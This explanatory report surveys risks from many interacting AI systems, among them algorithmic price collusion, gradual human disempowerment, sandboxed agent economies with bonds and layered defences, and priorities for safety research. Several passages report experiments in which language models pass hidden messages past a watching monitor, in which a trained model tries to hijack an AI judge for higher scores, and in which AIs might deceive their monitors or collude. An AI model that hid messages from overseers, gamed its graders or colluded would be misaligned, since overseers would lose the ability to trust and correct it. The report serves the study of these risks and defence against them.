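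Collusion has probably already happened with fairly simple software. When German petrol stations began to use pricing algorithms in 2017, profit margins rose by 28 per cent in markets with two stations. Hammond and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the algorithms had adapted in ways that kept prices high. This can happen without anyone intending it, because an algorithm that seeks profit can learn to avoid price wars.

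The same problem threatens Naam's plan for AIs that check each other. In one experiment, researchers asked language models to pass each other hidden messages in innocent-looking text while another model watched. GPT-2 couldn't do it, GPT-3.5 succeeded 18 per cent of the time, and GPT-4 26 per cent. Hammond and colleagues also trained a small model on documents that mentioned how to trick AI judges, then asked it to write film reviews that would get high scores. The model tried to hijack the judge in 4 per cent of cases when told that another AI would do the scoring, but never when told the scorer was human.

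Cotra worries about collusion on a much larger scale, like the deal between American and Chinese AIs in *AI 2027*. Developers are likely to train both countries' military AIs in broadly similar ways, so both sets might turn out misaligned.

Conflict between AIs can take ordinary forms, such as overfishing. Hammond and colleagues describe a test in which groups of AI agents shared a lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. The best of the 15 models kept the resource from collapsing only 54 per cent of the time. In a simulation with eight AI-run countries, all five models tested showed some escalation, even from a neutral start.

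Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that long wars between AIs, with people as civilian casualties, could make a one-off gamble on a single AI the safer choice. If that gamble had a 30 per cent chance of ending in disaster, and a world with many AIs had a 1 per cent chance of a disastrous war each year, the cumulative risk of such a war would pass 30 per cent after about 36 years and reach 63 per cent after a century. But people in a world with many AIs would have decades to reduce the yearly risk, or to create a singleton by agreement if they couldn't.

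Some failures can happen without hostility between AIs. In a simulated network of up to a million AI agents, a single doctored image corrupted them all, because each corrupted agent passed the instructions on. A world with five companies and billions of agents may therefore have only about five independent points of failure. Miscoordination looks easier to fix, since better communication would probably solve most problems of that kind. When Hammond and colleagues trained one model on American driving rules and another on Indian ones, the pair failed to clear a path for an emergency vehicle in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

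Most of these experiments used models that are now several generations old, in artificial settings. Newer models may be much better at managing a lake, and also at hiding messages, since that skill improved with each generation tested. Hammond and colleagues also deliberately leave out most of the benefits of having many AIs.

### Whether competition rewards ruthless AIs

Even if most AIs start out friendly to people, friendly AIs may not remain the majority. Helping people takes resources that a selfish AI can spend on growth. Suppose selfish AIs double their resources every year and friendly ones grow a tenth more slowly. If both groups start with half of all resources, the friendly share falls to a third after ten years and to 3 per cent after fifty. If friendly AIs start with 99 per cent, the selfish ones still catch up after about 66 years.

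There are several ways to avoid this. A patient AI could grow as fast as its selfish rivals now and help people later, although it would have to keep the same goals throughout. If friendly AIs were a large majority, they could also pass laws against the worst behaviour and tax everyone to support people, which would remove the selfish AIs' advantage. And as long as people choose which AIs to buy, an AI with a reputation for ruthlessness will lose sales.

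Hammond and colleagues report a mildly encouraging experiment. Groups of AI agents repeatedly chose whether to cooperate, and each new generation could inherit the strategies of the most successful agents in the last. Groups of Claude agents went on cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time. GPT-4 agents started at about 70 per cent and declined, and Gemini agents often fell below 60 per cent. Selection therefore doesn't always destroy cooperation. But each group contained only one kind of model, so the experiment doesn't show how well cooperative agents would do among agents built on other models that exploit them.

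### Losing influence without a takeover

People could also lose control of the future without any AI trying to seize it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies and governments serve people fairly well today partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because companies and states need them as workers, taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Wages have made up about 60 per cent of American output for more than a century. If AIs do the work more cheaply, companies and countries that insist on employing people will lose to those that don't, and the need for people will disappear.

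Life might still seem to be improving. If the economy grew a hundredfold while people's incomes from work doubled, the share of output that people earned would fall from 60 per cent to 1.2 per cent. They would be much less able to outbid AIs for land or energy, and in the more extreme version they couldn't afford the necessities. Owning property might not be enough protection either. Kulveit and colleagues mention the English landed aristocracy, which entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the advantages but lost power to entrepreneurs.

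A future state run by AIs has been compared to countries that live on oil revenue and can ignore their citizens. The comparison is apt, but Norway is an exception. It was already a democracy when it became a big oil exporter, and it has remained one, so strong institutions may survive a change in where a state's money comes from. However, Norway still needs Norwegians to run its courts and serve in its army, while a state run by AIs wouldn't need its citizens for either.

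Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI companies and giving the money to everyone would leave people dependent on a state that no longer depended on them. Aligning each AI with its owner wouldn't solve the problem either, because thousands of AI lobbyists could each do exactly what their company wanted and together make the law worse for people.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, observes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI alongside a gradual loss of human power. People would keep much of their bargaining power if progress stalled while they still did a tenth of the essential work, and a sudden takeover might come first if progress were extremely fast.

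Gradual disempowerment could happen under a singleton as well as among many competing AIs. It is usually considered a danger of plurality because competition makes it hard for anyone to choose to keep people involved. A singleton could decide to keep people in charge, but everything would depend on that one agency's choice. A world government with AI soldiers and AI taxpayers would need its citizens even less than today's states do, and no rival could offer them refuge.

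Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how many important decisions AIs make, limiting AI's influence through taxes and compulsory human oversight, giving people AI delegates to represent them, and studying how to align whole societies rather than single machines. They admit that limits on AI would mostly delay the process, since countries that ignored them would grow faster. They also admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

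### Rules for an economy of AI agents

More specific plans exist for preventing harm when many AI agents interact. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, consider a future in which general intelligence first appears as a patchwork of narrower agents. For example, one agent might divide the work of writing a financial report among three others, with one finding company filings, another extracting the figures and a third analysing them. Testing each agent separately would not reveal what the group could do.

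They propose governing such agents through the market in which they work. Agents would operate in a sandbox, a controlled environment with few, monitored connections to banks, infrastructure and the open internet. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) classifies such economies by whether people designed them and how freely things pass between them and the human economy. It treats an undesigned, open economy as the default. Insulation would stop a crash among AI agents from spreading before anyone could respond, but it would also make them less useful, because most of their value comes from acting in the real world. According to Cheeky Pint, Altman regards sandboxing superhuman models as an unsolved problem.

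Inside the sandbox, each agent would have an unforgeable identity tied to a legal owner. Before doing risky work, an agent would have to deposit a bond, which it would lose if an independent overseer found that it had behaved maliciously or negligently. If a fraud would earn $1 million and the overseer catches one fraud in five, the bond has to exceed $5 million to make the fraud unprofitable (assuming the agent keeps the proceeds even when caught). Bonds could work well against ordinary crime, but they couldn't deter an attempt to take over the world, because losing the deposit wouldn't matter to an agent that succeeded.

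Tomašev and colleagues therefore want four layers of defence: the design of the market, safety standards for each agent, constant monitoring, and outside regulation. If each layer misses one attack in ten and the layers fail independently, only one attack in ten thousand gets past all four. But if every layer misses the same attacks, one in ten gets through. An AI that could deceive its tests might also deceive its monitors, so the true figure could be much closer to one in ten.

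Competition is also a problem for these rules, because safety checks make an agent slower and more expensive, so careful agents may lose business to reckless ones. Tomašev and colleagues suggest safety certificates that let careful agents charge more, and insurance that costs more for risky ones. They would also tax or restrict anyone who accumulated too much computing power within the market.

All of this needs a central authority to keep the register of identities and halt the agents in an emergency. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or the AIs themselves, could capture it. An unstoppable authority with the power to halt every AI agent in the world would be very close to a singleton. Several national authorities with compatible rules would be safer in that respect, though a dangerous agent could then look for the country with the weakest authority.

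Researchers in cooperative AI address the dangers of conflict by studying how AIs and people can reach mutually beneficial agreements. People often fail to make good deals because they can't trust each other's promises. AI programs might be able to read each other's code and check in advance what the other would do. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* describes a future in which personal AIs find partners, negotiate terms and make the promises binding for millions of people at once. In early 2025, Hammond and colleagues found that many theoretical results in this area had not yet been turned into practical mechanisms.

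The same tools could make matters worse. An AI that can commit to keeping a promise can also commit to carrying out a threat, and AIs that trust each other completely would be very good at fixing prices. Work on cooperation therefore has to include ways to detect collusion, and probably some limits on what AIs may commit to.

### Selling the best model and obeying the law

Cotra's two rules would make companies sell whatever models they use internally, and train their models to obey the law rather than the company. The sales rule is meant to keep power from concentrating. Rivals could use the leader's best model in their research and train their own models on its answers (distillation), and outsiders could test it for faults. But the rule would equalise only the quality of AI, and a company with more chips could still run more copies.

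The rule also increases the danger if a single misuse is enough to cause disaster. Even models that are safe separately may be dangerous together. In a test that Hammond and colleagues describe, neither a careful, capable model nor a weaker one without safeguards produced insecure code more than 3 per cent of the time. When researchers divided the work between the two models, the success rate was 43 per cent. A compromise would be to sell the most dangerous models only to vetted buyers, but then somebody has to decide who may defend themselves, and that shouldn't be the leading company.

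Training AIs to obey the law would help whether one company led or ten did. A law-abiding AI would refuse to help its company's chief executive seize power, and would refuse to defraud another company's AI. But some of the harm in a world with many AIs would be legal. Hammond and colleagues note that existing law may not cover AIs that collude without an agreement. American and Chinese AIs could also fight each other while obeying their own countries' laws. And if AIs came to write most legislation, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, an AI that obeyed the law would gradually no longer be obeying people.

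To check the sales rule, inspectors could compare the models that staff use with the ones on sale. The law rule is harder to check because inspectors can't read a model's goals from its weights, so they would probably have to watch the training.

### Measures that pull in different directions

Some measures are useful whichever future arrives, while others help in one and do little or cause trouble in the other:

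| Measure | If one AI or owner could come to dominate | If many hold power | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better alignment methods | A good winner is more likely | More of the AIs are safe | A shared method can fail everywhere at once |
| Secure software and data centres | Takeover is slower and harder | One bad AI does less harm | A good AI can't disable a bad one |
| Law-abiding AIs | A would-be ruler has fewer helpers | All AIs meet a minimum standard | Lawmakers gain a lot of power |
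| Independent inspection | Others get an early warning | Rivals have less reason to fear each other | Secrets may leak |
| Identities and bonds for agents | Little effect | Owners have to answer for harm | Someone could capture the register |
| Selling internal models | Domination is less likely | Defenders can keep up | Dangerous abilities are on sale |
| Keeping the race close | Domination is less likely | The balance of power lasts | Developers have less time for safety |

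Security is the least controversial of these. In the Cheeky Pint interview, Altman discusses serious flaws that AI had recently found in PHP, a programming language used by much of the web, and says he expects many more serious flaws to turn up than people think. He bets that engineers will build systems and networks in a completely new way. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* gives the core of the seL4 operating system as an example of what that could look like. It gives each component only the access it needs, and mathematicians have proved that the barriers between components hold, so an intruder who breaks into one part can't automatically reach the rest. Naam would also give defenders broad access to AI so that they can secure their own sites.

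Strong data-centre security is the better choice under uncertainty because it leaves people able to change course, and a government can still switch off a secure data centre on its own territory. The drawback is that if every data centre were impregnable, a well-aligned AI could not shut down a misaligned one in another country. Someone who was sure that the first superintelligence would be good might therefore prefer weak defences, so that it could disarm its rivals, but hardly anyone has good grounds to be that sure.

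A close race restrains the leader but leaves less time for safety work. A developer three months ahead can spend three months making its AI safer and still finish level with its rival, but one a week ahead can't. Narrowing the lead therefore reduces the danger from a tyrant and increases the danger from a misaligned AI. Which danger is bigger depends on how hard alignment turns out to be.

An agreement to slow down together would avoid much of this conflict. If all developers paused for six months, a follower three months behind would still be three months behind, and everyone would have six more months for safety research. A shared ceiling on capability would bring developers closer together, since followers could keep advancing while the leader waited at the limit. Both kinds of agreement need inspection, because a developer that secretly carried on would gain the most. Inspection is therefore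 unusually valuable, because it is a safeguard in its own right and also allows a close race with enough time for safety research.

### How to divide the effort

The likelihood of each future is a poor guide to where the next researcher should work. Suppose a plural future has an 80 per cent chance and a singleton 20 per cent. A research team can choose one of three projects, with these invented effects on the risk of disaster:

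| Project | Reduction in risk if there is a singleton | Reduction in risk if the future is plural | Expected reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing a bad singleton | 3 points | none | 0.6 points |
| Rules for AI agents | none | 0.5 points | 0.4 points |
| Better alignment | 2 points | 0.5 points | 0.8 points |

Better alignment is worth most because it helps in both futures. Preventing a bad singleton is worth more than writing rules for AI agents because the team can do more to reduce that risk, even though the singleton is four times less likely. If people could recover from half the disasters in a plural future but none under a singleton, the expected reduction in permanent disasters from the rules for agents would fall to 0.2 points.

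On the other hand, the first few people to study a neglected problem often make the fastest progress. Tomašev and colleagues and Hammond and colleagues both found in 2025 that most safety research concerned a single AI system, so an extra researcher may well achieve more by studying groups of AIs. That is a better reason to prepare for a future with many AIs than the fact that such a future is likely.

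Preparing for a future with many AIs can sometimes wait, because people who still hold some power can correct their mistakes later, but it can't wait where problems become harder to fix with time. Email's designers didn't make it verify senders, and people have been fighting spam and forged addresses for decades as a result. Identities for AI agents would be much easier to introduce before billions of agents are in use. Laws that keep people in command of armies, police forces and courts will also be easiest to pass while governments still need people as workers and soldiers.
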